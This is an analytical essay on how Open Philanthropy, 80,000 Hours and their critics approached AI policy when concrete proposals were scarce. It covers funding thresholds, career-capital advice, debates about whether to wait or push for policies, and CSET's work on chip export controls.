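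Open Philanthropy funded CSET even though it thought the grant might do harm. Advisers can wait for the details of a policy and can oppose a bad law as well as support a good one, so funding good advice seemed a way around not knowing whether a policy would help or harm. But Open Philanthropy worried that CSET could draw attention to AI and so bring about heavy government involvement, which might be harmful at that stage. It also admitted that the grant might be premature, since so little was known about the risks on which CSET would advise. It went ahead because it trusted CSET's leaders to be careful and thought the possible benefit was large.

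CSET's plans included giving policymakers practical options, so Open Philanthropy was paying others to develop proposals while it had no settled list of its own. When Open Philanthropy increased its support in 2021, CSET reported total funding of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. It had produced over 120 reports, and former staff were working at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and for Congress. These figures come from CSET itself and measure its output and contacts, not whether any official made a better decision as a result.

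Smaller grants trained people who were already in government. Open Philanthropy gave the Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, $400,000 for a series of seminars on AI, partly in the hope of finding and supporting influential experts. A larger grant followed in January 2022 and paid for courses to give congressional staff and other policymakers better access to technical expertise. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)* puts that grant at about $2 million over two years. Open Philanthropy also ran a fellowship that placed people in think tanks and congressional offices. It told applicants that fellows in Congress would help draft legislation, so some could expect to face the aide's problem themselves.

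Few goals had enough support for the funder to promote them directly. Muehlhauser mentioned research on high assurance (strong grounds for confidence that an advanced AI system will behave as intended) and efforts to make people aware of how hard this is. In 2021 he added particular lines of alignment research. In 2017 Flynn had thought governments could safely fund similar safety research. The list of safe recommendations had not obviously grown much in those four years, although Muehlhauser gave only examples and may have had others in mind.

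The funder later gave a similar account of its early approach in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a 2025 essay by Berger and Oehlsen. They recalled that there had been few obvious ways to improve the outcome, so the organisation had paid for academic research, new institutions and the training of experts, and had given grantees considerable freedom. Many of the grantees disagreed about what the risks were and how to reduce them, which Berger and Oehlsen considered an advantage. This is a reasonable way to fund a field when nobody knows which view is right, but an official who asked several of these grantees for advice could not expect them to agree.

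By 2025 the funder was more willing to name policies. The work Berger and Oehlsen found valuable included proposals, such as California's SB 53 bill, to make large AI developers adopt certain safety and security practices. They still saw substantial disagreement among experts about how different policies would affect the risks. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and that the main constraint on its spending is now staff time. That total covers much more than policy and reflects a belief that transformative AI may arrive soon, so it is weak evidence that the old strategic questions have been answered.

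### Whether a funder's threshold suits an official

A funder's threshold for supporting a policy depends on opportunity cost. A million dollars spent on a campaign for an AI bill can't also pay for malaria nets or alignment research, so the campaign has to be better than those alternatives. A senator voting on the same bill usually only has to decide whether the law would be better with it than without it.

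Muehlhauser's risky grant can show the difference. Suppose the $1 million would have paid for a campaign, and that the 40 per cent chance of no effect is the chance that the bill fails to pass. In the remaining cases the bill passes, and it is twice as likely to do good as harm. Passing it is therefore worth:

(2/3 × 100) − (1/3 × 100) ≈ 33 units

If someone else pays for the campaign and the bill comes to a vote, the senator should support it unless something better is available. With a limit of $30,000 a unit, the funder was also right not to pay for the campaign. An aide who heard only that the funder had declined to back the bill might wrongly conclude that the bill was bad.

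By the funder's own estimates, 25 of the 33 grants in American policy and science fell short of the higher bar but would still produce benefits worth at least 100 times their cost. Those estimates were rough and probably too high. Even if they were ten times too high, the work would still have produced at least $10 in benefits for each dollar spent, and most governments would welcome a policy with that return.

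Officials' time is limited too. A senator can press for only a few bills in a session, and an aide who spends a year drafting one has less time for the others. Because of path dependence, the senator also has a reason to wait if better information is likely to arrive soon. But waiting is risky too. According to Berger and Oehlsen, the funder itself estimated in 2016 that there was at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036. And once others bring a bill to the floor, the senator has to vote with whatever information is available.

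A lower threshold helps only with policies that can be expected to do more good than harm. In 2021, Muehlhauser doubted whether the field could tell which goals were beneficial at all, which is a stronger claim than that they fell below his bar. If a bill is as likely to do harm as good, and the harm would be as large as the good, passing it gains nothing in expectation, however easy it is to pass.

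How useful his diagnosis is to an official therefore depends on how many goals were rejected because it was unclear whether they would do good or harm, and how many because they seemed too small. He published no such breakdown, but he did tell a critic that some people who rejected the goal of making governments better informed about AI thought it unimportant rather than harmful. Their view is a good reason for a funder to spend its money elsewhere, but not for an official to turn down the help.

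## The advice to build a career and wait

Career advisers had to recommend jobs before anyone had settled which policies to support, because graduates can't save up their working years as a funder can save money. Between 2017 and 2021, the advisers shifted their emphasis from research towards long careers in or near government.

### From research questions to government jobs

Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* gave an early version of the advice. The guide was new in June 2017, when Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Much of the guide consists of questions that researchers had yet to answer. One was whether AI would help hackers more than defenders of computer systems, and whether governments should subsidise the defenders' computing power. Another was which signs of progress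 would justify a rule to keep cheap autonomous weapons out of private hands. A third was whether developers should agree in advance on what counts as a risky release of an AI system, and whether anyone could enforce that agreement.

Brundage thought strategic analysis and the search for workable solutions were probably more valuable at the time than advocacy, because there were few good proposals to promote. He expected advocacy to matter more later, if a preferred solution needed many people's support.

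Some readers wanted to carry out policies rather than study them. Brundage could not tell them which office to aim for, since that would depend on which policies people developed in the meantime. He suggested that they build career capital, work their way up and move if political changes favoured a different agency. He thought carrying out long-term AI policy would probably not become critical for years, so people without credentials in the subject could spend the next few years acquiring them. Flynn gave most of his readers similar advice that year.

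This timetable relied on a distinction between short-term issues, such as liability for driverless cars, and long-term ones, such as the safety of systems as capable as people. Brundage soon had doubts about it. In *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a 2019 podcast from 80,000 Hours, he called the distinction "super overblown" and admitted that his own writing for the organisation had helped to spread it. He now thought AI was advancing more gradually, and that some measures, such as building connections between AI laboratories, would help with both kinds of problem. If he was right, an official working on the AI of 2019 was already doing some of the long-term work, and had less reason to treat those years as preparation.

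By then 80,000 Hours had hired a specialist on AI policy careers, Niel Bowerman. His article on American policy careers appears in 80,000 Hours' *Long-term AI policy* archive with the date January 2019. Bowerman drew on conversations with three senior US officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers and a number of outside advisers and researchers. In the summary it posted that year, 80,000 Hours based its case for these careers more on people than on policies. It argued that good outcomes would be more likely if more thoughtful people in government understood AI and cared about its long-term effects, and that there was room for hundreds to build expertise in roles that "may one day" let them work on the most relevant parts of AI policy.

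The current online version of 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) is a revision from July 2023. The same sentence in its summary no longer contains the words "one day". The revision also strengthens the warning that such a career might have little social impact, changing "a chance" to "a significant chance".

Muehlhauser's 2021 post included four pieces of advice for longtermists who wanted to work on AI governance:

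- Give particular weight to trying things out, developing aptitudes and building career capital.
- Consider aiming for influence later, by earning credibility over many years of service while continuing to study how to use it.
- Help to increase the number of thoughtful longtermists with relevant skills.
- Contribute to research that might provide strategic clarity.

In his advice about research, he warned that earlier attempts, including his own, had not clearly succeeded. The work had to be correct, convincing to others and thorough enough to guide action, which is difficult to achieve in one project. In most cases he recommended that people who still wanted to try first study widely, talk to veterans of the field and work in a government or a leading AI company, ideally both. They could also answer a narrow question chosen by someone with that experience.

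Flynn had put research before government work, but Muehlhauser was telling would-be strategists to go into government before they tried to clarify anything. His advice was largely in line with what a reader had told Flynn in 2017, that people learn how institutions work by dealing with them.

Muehlhauser also suggested that this credibility would be useful in an "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years in which people might make the decisions that most affect the outcome of transformative AI. He guessed that if such a period came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years. He expected many of the important decisions to be made by technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, by companies with very large amounts of computing power, and perhaps by a few chip companies.

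He offered no argument for these dates, and noted that many of the most important decisions might come before the period began. The range is also very wide for someone planning a career, since the decisive years could begin at almost any point in their working life. A person who was 25 when he wrote would be 29 in 2025 and 64 in 2060.

### Why credibility might be worth more than a proposal

Credibility is hard to build quickly. *The US AI policy landscape*, a 2025 career guide from 80,000 Hours, gives the example of COVID-19, when people who had spent years on biosecurity became trusted advisers almost overnight. Someone who took up the subject in March 2020 could not have built the same reputation in time, even by reading the same papers. According to 80,000 Hours' introduction to an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, he similarly thought that AI experts needed to move to Washington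 and spend years building relationships with people in government, instead of gathering in universities and AI companies.

Credibility also keeps its value when nobody knows which policy will turn out to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of four equally likely policies will prove to be the right one. A specialist who has prepared for one policy does 10 units of good if it is the right one and none otherwise, for an expected contribution of 2.5 units. A generalist with good contacts and a knowledge of procedure does 6 units of good whichever policy is needed. The specialist would need a better than 60 per cent chance of having chosen correctly to have the higher expected contribution.

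But the example assumes that specialists learn nothing they can use elsewhere, which is unlikely. A person who has drafted a bill, found it a sponsor and taken it through a committee knows a good deal about passing other bills. If specialists could do 5 units of good on a policy they had not prepared for, their expected contribution would be:

(0.25 × 10) + (0.75 × 5) = 6.25 units

That is slightly more than the generalist's 6. Dafoe had made a related point about people who draft plans for international control. The uncertainty is a reason to learn things that are useful for many policies, and promoting a particular proposal may be a good way to learn them. But a bill promoted for practice might pass and do harm, so the argument works best for proposals that would do little damage if wrong.

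A job in government also teaches things that are hard to learn outside. Brundage thought that much of what there is to know about who the key people are and which ideas have a political chance is tacit and not found in books or articles. Muehlhauser hoped that officials who understood their colleagues' incentives and constraints would also become better strategists. For instance, a researcher might favour compulsory inspections of AI companies, but only somebody who had worked in the relevant department might know that it had no inspectors and little chance of getting the money to hire them.

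Even if the AI work never came, the years might not be wasted. 80,000 Hours pointed out in its 2023 revision that an official could instead work on pandemics or on preventing war between great powers. Muehlhauser's advice was therefore less risky for someone who would have been content with an ordinary career in public service than for someone who cared only about AI.

### Twenty senior posts

How many people should follow this path? In 2023, 80,000 Hours thought it would be valuable to have at least 20 senior people in the US government who were familiar with the issues around advanced AI, since it expected at least that many senior offices to be involved. It supposed that a typical entrant had about a 10 per cent chance of reaching a senior role:

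20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 entrants

That is more than three times Clarke's 2022 guess for the whole of longtermist AI governance.

The 10 per cent is only a supposition, but another calculation in the article gives it some support. On a very simple model, an average federal employee in Washington spends 6 per cent of their career in the Senior Executive Service, the tier just below political appointees. If those who reach this tier stay for half their careers, 12 per cent of employees must reach it. 80,000 Hours guessed that its readers' chances were better than average, and better still for graduates of the top law and policy schools, but it had collected no data on this.

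Twenty is also an average. If each of the 200 had an independent 10 per cent chance, fewer than 20 would reach senior posts a little under half the time. In practice their chances would be correlated, because many senior posts go to political appointees, who can lose their jobs together after one election.

A larger difficulty is that a senior post may have nothing to do with AI when the important decision comes. If only one in four senior people held a relevant post at that time, 200 entrants would supply five of them, and it would take 800 to supply 20. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it was hard to predict which part of government would make the decisions. It suggested becoming someone whose advice others seek, so that whichever office was responsible would consult that person. This helps, but an adviser to the responsible office usually has less power than its head.

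Nine out of ten entrants would never reach a senior role, and 80,000 Hours thought the median person working on AI policy would have little social impact. It recommended the path anyway because a few people might have a very large impact. Open Philanthropy's hits-based giving follows the same reasoning, but a funder can make many grants, while a person has only one career. Counting only senior roles also leaves out whatever the other 180 people achieve in less senior jobs, which could be considerable. An aide who drafts a senator's amendment may affect a law more than the head of an office in another department.

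It also doesn't cover what the 20 would recommend. If they disagreed as much as Muehlhauser's veterans did, one of them might delay a scheme that another had spent a year designing.

### What to do without an agenda

80,000 Hours advised its recruits to look out for path dependence while they had no policies of their own to promote. They were to ask which parts of AI policy were most likely to contain early decisions with lasting effects on advanced AI, and to spot these decisions before they became obvious, because by then it might be too late to change course. Its suggestions in 2023 included research collaborations with other countries, limits on foreign investment in AI start-ups, visas for AI researchers and a possible licensing regime.

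Some of these subjects were not new. 80,000 Hours' *Helen Toner on security and emerging technology*, an interview with Toner, who helped set up CSET, lists immigration in its introduction as the main area of policy that advances in AI should already be affecting. An official who worked on visas might therefore have had useful work to do even if their job didn't mention AI.

The other task was to stop bad policies. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they were seldom responsible for remarkably good things, and thought they had more often helped by keeping the government from adopting policies that would have done unintended harm. 80,000 Hours expected the same pattern in AI policy. It had not been able to check officials' examples of their own influence, and people may remember stopping bad ideas more readily than stopping good ones. But the account fits much government work, since an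 official who receives a draft for comment can object to a clause without having a better bill to offer.

The objection still requires a judgement about what is harmful, so the advice to stop bad policies was useful mainly when a policy was plainly bad. Almost anyone in the field would have tried to stop a defence directive that let software authorise a nuclear launch. But if a draft required a licence to train very large AI systems, uncertainty about whether the rule would do good or harm would affect a person who wanted to block it as much as a person who wanted to propose it, because blocking a good rule also does harm.

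An ordinary official would often object to a plainly bad policy too. 80,000 Hours admitted that it did not know how much better someone concerned about the long-term effects of AI would decide than a typical talented official. Someone with that concern would add most where the danger was real but easy to miss, such as an investment rule that seemed to concern only trade but would make rival AI developers less willing to cooperate. To recognise such a danger, an official needs some idea of how AI will develop and what makes rivals cooperate, and these were among the questions researchers had not settled. More of the missing research would therefore have improved even the interim work.

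### What waiting could cost

80,000 Hours warned that senior decision-makers need to know about many subjects, and that people working towards those jobs would probably spend most of their time on matters with no direct connection to AI. Someone who spent a fifth of their time on AI would have the equivalent of two years' full-time work on it after ten years. Some of the skills they learned in their other work would be hard to use outside government. Partly for this reason, even in 2023, 80,000 Hours generally recommended a policy job at a leading AI company over one of similar seniority in Washington, with the option of moving into government later.

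People may also drift from their original aim. Officials earn trust by serving their superiors well, and 80,000 Hours told recruits that they might have to carry out plans they disagreed with. After ten years, a person might come to share the department's priorities. Someone who still cared about advanced AI might hesitate to risk a hard-won reputation on a bill that colleagues would find strange. A change of mind can be an improvement if the original aim was mistaken. Muehlhauser's remedy was to keep studying the subject alongside the job. This is hard to do if, as 80,000 Hours reported, people who want to advance quickly in government often work up to 80 hours a week.

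Someone could do all this well and still gain influence too late. Muehlhauser did not say how likely each year in his range was, but suppose that the decisive period was equally likely to begin in any year between 2025 and 2060. A person who entered government in 2021 and needed ten years to gain influence would be ready in 2031, with a 6 in 35 chance (about 17 per cent) that the period had already begun. If gaining influence took 20 years, the chance would be 16 in 35 (about 46 per cent). A period that lasted 15 years might still be under way when the person was ready, though the early decisions would be hard to undo.

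Some opportunities to pass laws are much shorter. 80,000 Hours cites the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded the US government's surveillance powers and passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress passed new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, his novel about the meatpacking industry. In six weeks, a well-placed aide can call people who already trust them and adapt an existing draft, but can't find out which policy would help. An aide who had spent ten years acquiring contacts would therefore need other people to have written proposals in the meantime.

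The advice is riskier if everybody follows it. One person can reasonably leave the drafting to others and concentrate on gaining influence, but if all 200 do so, they may reach the decisive period with good contacts but no proposals. Muehlhauser's advice avoids this in principle, since he also asked for more research and told people in government to keep studying, but he did not say how many people should do each.

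### What changed by 2025

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, politicians began to pay far more attention to AI. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* still described a lot of uncertainty about which strategies would be best, but said that parts of the community might be starting to agree on some ideas.

The guide that 80,000 Hours published in November 2025 goes further, suggesting policies to work on for readers with different concerns. Those worried about catastrophic misuse of AI might work on rules that make companies liable for serious harm, or on insurance that rewards better safeguards. Those worried about conflict between countries might work on international safety standards, or on making access to the most advanced chips conditional on good security. For those who fear that AI systems will take control, the guide suggests compulsory safety evaluations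 before release, or public funding for research on more secure systems. *The US AI policy landscape* lists general policy levers, including testing, industrial policy and export controls.

These are still not concrete policy proposals. An aide who wanted to require safety evaluations would have to find out which agency could run them, which systems they should cover and what should happen to one that failed. 80,000 Hours also warns that its examples show how to reason from a problem to a policy and are not necessarily the most important tools. Strict liability was also on Flynn's 2017 list of open questions. Liability's appearance in the 2025 guide shows that 80,000 Hours was willing to suggest working on it, but not that anyone had resolved Flynn's doubts.

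Career capital still comes first among the guide's recommendations. 80,000 Hours advises people early in their careers not to focus too narrowly on AI jobs, and says an internship in Congress, where much of the work is answering phones, may help them more than an AI job that brings fewer contacts and weaker credentials. The main change is in how long it advises them to prepare. It suggests that readers who expect the most important decisions within three to five years consider a short master's degree instead of a long doctorate, a fellowship that quickly places them in government, or a job with a member of Congress, where a strong performer can go from intern to an influential role in two or three years. In the organisation's experience, people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy.

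The advice to build career capital was no less prominent once 80,000 Hours had policies to suggest, so the shortage of proposals was probably not the only reason for it. Most of the reasons given in 2025 would apply equally to someone entering health or transport policy. Newcomers need contacts, have to learn how laws are made, and can't be sure which office will matter in five years.

The small number of research jobs was another reason to recommend government. According to *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, an undated career profile, it had until recently been very hard to become a researcher in the field without quickly becoming one of its top 30 or so people. Those who could not find a research job could keep building expertise or focus on policy jobs instead. Better proposals would have given the people who chose policy jobs more to do, but would not have created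 more research jobs.

The shortage had a clearer effect on other parts of the advice. Brundage gave it as his reason for putting research ahead of advocacy, and he could not recommend a particular office because he did not know which policies people would develop. Muehlhauser also presented his advice about future influence as something to do while strategic clarity was lacking. If either of them had had a good bill to promote in 2017, he could have sent recruits to the responsible committee and told them what to work on.

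The comparison with 2025 can't show how much each cause mattered, because by then many people also expected powerful AI sooner, which gave them a reason to spend less time preparing regardless of the supply of policy ideas. 80,000 Hours may also have kept recommending career capital partly out of habit, since it has always offered general career advice.

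## The view that there was already enough to push for

Flynn and the career advisers treated the years before good proposals arrived as time to prepare. Other people in and around effective altruism thought that waiting had its own drawbacks and that an aide could already find policies worth supporting.

### Who acts while others wait

Within days of Flynn's 2017 post, a reader called klevanoff, who claimed an inside view of policymaking, questioned the consensus against early proposals (*All of klevanoff's Comments + Replies*). Klevanoff accepted most of what Flynn had written but disagreed about whether the uncertainty would ever go away.

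AI strategy is full of what planners call wicked problems, which are so bound up with politics and with one another that nobody can fully define them. Klevanoff therefore thought that confidence in many recommendations would have to stay fairly low. Further research may not be worth doing if it is expensive and leaves people nearly as unsure as before. In the earlier example, two years of research was worth 4 units because it raised the sponsors' chance of being right from 50 to 70 per cent. If it raised the chance only to 52 per cent, it would be worth 0.4 units, and even a small loss from delay would cancel that.

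Delay does some harm directly, and Klevanoff's example was the people who died before governments adopted sanitary standards. It also gives groups that care less about rigour or human welfare time to get their own policies adopted. Officials come to consult those groups, and their early influence tends to grow. Flynn had given path dependence as a reason to hold back, but Klevanoff pointed out that a bad law is just as hard to reverse when somebody else has passed it. Inaction would mean "the implementation of less considered policy".

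Suppose a less careful group will otherwise pass a bill with a 40 per cent chance of being right, which is worth 4 − 6 = −2 units. Replacing it with a bill that has a 50 per cent chance gains 2 units, even though the replacement is worth nothing by itself.

The gain depends on one bill replacing the other. A proposal could instead draw attention to AI and lead to legislation that nobody would otherwise have written, which was also one of Open Philanthropy's worries about CSET. Klevanoff had reasonable evidence that AI would get this attention anyway. China had just published a national AI strategy, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had set up an AI programme. Officials there had taken little notice of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, but noticed when Vladimir Putin spoke about AI's strategic importance.

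Klevanoff also distinguished publishing a proposal from enacting it. Research rarely becomes policy overnight, so once an idea is public, supporters and critics have time to find its faults, and the people who proposed it no longer have to do all the thinking themselves. An early proposal may also influence how officials see AI, and Klevanoff thought it better that they first see it as a safety problem than as a means of military advantage. Some early mistakes will be reversible and do little harm, while the same mistakes made later could do more damage.

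Even so, klevanoff only asked the field to decide how much uncertainty it would accept and to study which policies can be undone, without calling for immediate action or naming a bill to start with. Another reader, WillPearson, had a more definite suggestion. Politicians were already preparing for job losses from the AI of the day, so people worried about more powerful systems could work on that, earn a reputation, and stay in touch with the researchers trying to clarify the larger questions.

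The argument against waiting has since come up again in a dispute about regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that people disagree about how best to govern AI, but warn that demanding too high a standard of evidence before regulating can lead governments to systematically neglect certain risks. This supports klevanoff's case when the missing evidence is about how large a danger is, but less so when people agree about the danger and can't tell whether a particular law would make it worse.

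### Learning from mistakes

Another reply to Flynn, *AI policy is important, but we don’t really know where to begin*, questioned whether the research could ever make policy goals clear enough. It compared foreseeing every flaw in a policy to foreseeing every flaw in the design of an AI system, but said people are more likely to get a chance to correct their mistakes in policy. It also said some opportunities might last only one to five years. It argued that it might be better to start, watch what happened and adjust, and suggested programmes that connect AI researchers in different countries as one place to start.

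How good this advice is depends on how often a legislature repeals a law that turns out badly. Take a law that is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 of harm, and assume that its effects become clear within a year. If the legislature repeals a bad law promptly, the harm is only 2 units. Let *p* be the chance that it does so. The expected value of passing the law is then:

(0.5 × 10) + 0.5 × [(*p* × −2) + ((1 − *p*) × −10)] = 4*p*

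Trying the law is worth 4 units if repeal is certain and nothing if repeal never happens. Four units is also the value of the two years of research in the earlier example, but trying the law doesn't require a two-year wait. Flynn and this critic could therefore have agreed about almost everything except *p*.

Legislators can try to raise *p* by writing an expiry date into the law, so that it lapses unless they renew it. This isn't guaranteed to work. Congress put expiry dates on 16 provisions of the PATRIOT Act in 2001 but made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

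The assumption that effects show up within a year is also a strong one. If the first serious AI accident is a catastrophe, legislators who passed a liability rule may see several quiet years before it and conclude that the rule is working. Trial and error therefore suits policies with early, observable results, such as whether a company let inspectors in or researchers in two countries kept talking to each other.

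### The exchange of July 2021

Four years later, Muehlhauser received a similar challenge from someone who had worked in government. It came in a comment of 17 July 2021 on *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, from a user called weeatquince, who is almost certainly Sam Hilton. Weeatquince elsewhere gives his first name as Sam and says he ran the secretariat of the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations, an informal group of British MPs and peers. The group's page *About the Secretariat* names Hilton as one of the people who ran it. According to *Sam Hilton*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), he had spent five years as a policy adviser in the civil service, where he led the team responsible for civil nuclear safety policy and worked on financial stability at the Treasury.

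Muehlhauser had warned that several people had tried to work out which intermediate goals to pursue and found it very hard. Weeatquince thought almost nobody had tried. If they had, he would have expected lists of plausible goals, exercises to build agreement on them, and plans tested against several possible futures. He had read some impressive forecasting but very little of this work. When he asked people at organisations including GovAI and CSET about gaps in research, they repeatedly told him that policy research was not happening and was somebody else's job.

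He had also found the task fairly easy. His goal was for the people with influence over AI to be well equipped to make good decisions when they needed to, and he derived two policies from it. The first was that armed forces buying software or AI should have clear lines of responsibility. The second was that if governments regulated AI, experts should lead the work and the rules should specify outcomes. For example, a rule for cars would set how quickly a car must stop and leave the design of the brakes to the engineers.

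The procurement policy is close to something an aide could use. A defence ministry would use its purchasing rules to make a named person answerable for each system. It is also hard to see how the policy could make a catastrophe more likely. The advice on regulation is less complete. Regulators can easily measure a car's stopping distance, but to require that an AI system never deceive its operators, they would first need a reliable test for deception.

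Muehlhauser replied two days later. He agreed that little of this work was going on at any given time, but said people had done a fair amount of it privately over the years. He said it had usually failed to convince anyone who was not already sympathetic to its conclusions, and that people disagreed even about whether to make governments better informed about AI. Weeatquince was still surprised and wanted more of the work to be public. He added that officials need good incentives and room to act as well as knowledge.

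Neither man could easily check what the other described. Outsiders could not tell whether the private work had failed because its subject was too uncertain, because it was poor, or because its readers had already made up their minds. Weeatquince relied on his own confidence that longtermists would accept his goal, but Muehlhauser, who had discussed such goals with many of them, told him that some did not. Weeatquince also had a personal interest, since he had tried and failed to raise money for policy research earlier that year.

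### How a government planner would choose a goal

In October 2021 weeatquince wrote in *A practical guide to long-term planning* that good long-term plans usually start with a broad aim. Planners then set a high-level target 10 to 30 years ahead and more detailed targets for the next few years, and officials work out what to do now. Britain, for example, has a target of net zero emissions by 2050. An independent committee recommends limits on emissions for periods 5 to 15 years ahead, and the government chooses policies to meet them. He thought longtermists could similarly agree on a picture of a good world in 20 to 30 years and work backwards to ten-year targets.

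This was harder for AI than the climate example suggests. Nearly everyone who accepts the emissions target agrees that lower emissions are better, and officials can measure them. Muehlhauser's veterans could not agree on whether faster AI progress was good or bad, so they would have had the same disagreement over a ten-year target for its speed.

Another of his suggestions deals with uncertainty more directly. Planners who can't predict the future often accept a lower expected benefit in return for a policy that works acceptably in every scenario. For example, across three equally likely scenarios, a licensing law might do 30 units of good in one, nothing in another and 12 units of harm in the third, for an average of 6. A duty to report AI accidents to a government agency might do 4 units of good in each, for an average of 4. Someone maximising expected value chooses the licensing law, while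 a planner who wants to avoid harm in every scenario chooses the duty to report. The second choice doesn't require knowing which scenario will happen, only that the list of scenarios leaves out nothing important.

This method tends to produce modest policies, which a funder with a high threshold would turn down. Toby Ord, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, gave a further reason for the gap in a comment on the guide. He wrote that longtermists mainly used their concern for the future to decide which problems to work on, and thought that choosing well gave them most of their gains. Weeatquince mostly agreed. A community that was good at choosing problems might well have had few people who knew how to plan a ten-year programme.

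*APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, which weeatquince published in December 2025 about his own parliamentary work, also gives some evidence of how the advice worked in practice. The group started with about £30,000 and pressed for better long-term decisions across government, including better assessment of extreme risks. In 2020 the House of Lords set up a committee on risk planning, and in 2021 the government promised to review its risk assessment methods. By 2025 the government was assessing some risks over five years instead of two. But its public register of national risks still left out catastrophic risks from AI, officials had become only slightly more accountable for managing risk, and the rules on spending had not changed.

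He credited the parliamentary group with half of the outside work behind the changes to risk assessment, and estimated a 67 per cent chance that the changes would not have happened without the group. These are his own estimates, although he was willing to lower his claims. He had once claimed 95 per cent of the credit for the Scottish government's plan to appoint a commissioner for future generations. He cut this to 45 per cent because other groups had kept up the pressure, and he now thought the appointment somewhat unlikely.

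He was proud of the results, but concluded that more specific requests, aimed at particular risks, could have achieved more. His experience supports the dissenters on timing, since a tiny organisation got something done without waiting for strategic clarity. But it counts against the sort of goal he had recommended to Muehlhauser, because making government better at decisions in general turned out to be slow.

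### Proposals that already existed

Some of the field's accepted beliefs were already close to policy proposals. Researchers widely thought that a dangerous new AI system should stay in a sealed test environment, or sandbox, until its developers had good reason to trust it. While the US government was drafting voluntary guidance on AI risk, one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum was trying to get this recommendation included for risky systems that could improve themselves. The commenter worried that people who kept saying nobody knew which policies to support would miss such opportunities.

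Other proposals had more detail. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) set out ten ways to let outsiders check what AI developers claim about their systems, with a recommendation for each. It recommended that developers pay people who find safety flaws, as software companies do for security holes. It also recommended that developers share information about accidents and hire teams to attack their own systems, and that government funding bodies buy computing power for academics so that they could test companies' claims themselves.

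Most of these proposals needed only a company's decision, so developers could try them without a new law. In 2021 Twitter offered prizes to people who found bias in its image-cropping software, and in 2022 OpenAI, where Brundage worked, had outsiders probe its image generator DALL·E 2 before releasing it widely. In a January 2021 law, Congress ordered a study of shared computing power for researchers, though universities had also been lobbying for this. The proposals specified who should act and how, but the means were weak because companies could stop whenever they liked.

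Whittlestone and Clark, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), wanted governments to pay for staff and equipment to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology was already testing face-recognition software this way. Whittlestone and Clark thought that officials who tracked AI's progress would see dangerous capabilities sooner and rely less on companies for information. They suggested starting with small pilot projects. No government set up a body to test the most advanced general-purpose models until 2023, when Britain did.

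Monitoring is useful whether AI improves gradually or suddenly, so the proposal did not depend on settling Flynn's questions. It also left open what a government should do if the measurements were alarming. Jack Clark, its co-author and a founder of the AI company Anthropic, did not claim to know. In *Spicy takes about AI policy*, Clark (2022) wrote that people discussed problems such as bias partly because they could measure and audit them, while many long-term problems went undiscussed because "no one has a clue what to do about them". Clark worked on policy full-time and had published a proposal of his own, so his remark counts against the view that the field was merely too timid to use what it had.

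The largest set of proposals came from outside effective altruism. Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, under the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to advise on AI and defence. Its final report of March 2021 ran to more than 700 pages and included draft legislation, which is what Tom Kalil advised outsiders to supply. Among much else, the commission asked:

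- Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year, reaching $32 billion in 2026.
- Congress to give chipmakers a 40 per cent tax credit for investing in the United States.
- The President to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

Federal research spending did not rise nearly as fast as proposed. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 gave chipmakers a 25 per cent credit and about $39 billion in subsidies, but Congress had authorised a subsidy programme before the commission reported, so the Act can't be attributed to the commission's advice. In its October 2022 nuclear policy, the Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of such decisions.

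An aide in 2021 therefore had plenty of proposals to give a senator, but it was unclear whether they would reduce the risk from transformative AI. The nuclear commitment would be welcome in almost any future, but doubling research spending every year meant taking a firm position on a question that Flynn had listed as open.

### What CSET proposed on chips

Computer chips were the area where people funded by Open Philanthropy came closest to a large policy that a government then adopted. One of the earliest detailed versions was *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, which Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of CSET published with the Brookings Institution in April 2020. Flynn is a surprising author because, before joining CSET, he had written a case for waiting.

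China was spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories, but these needed equipment that only a few countries could supply, chiefly the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Khan and Flynn proposed that the three governments deny export licences for the equipment used in advanced factories. China would then have to keep buying its best chips from democracies, which could cut off particular buyers, such as a weapons laboratory or a surveillance company. The proposal specified which governments should act, what they should do and how this would affect where advanced chips could be made. Khan developed the plan in further reports for CSET, including *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* in January 2021.

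The idea predated Khan's report. American officials had already pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China, and in 2020 the United States restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. The National Security Commission made similar recommendations on chipmaking equipment two months after the report. CSET's contribution was to work out in detail which machines mattered, who made them, and how hard they would be for China to replace.

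### What the government adopted

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, issued rules that went further. They restricted exports of equipment for advanced Chinese factories, as CSET had proposed, and required Americans to get a licence before helping to run those factories. They also restricted exports of the most powerful chips to any buyer in China, for any use.

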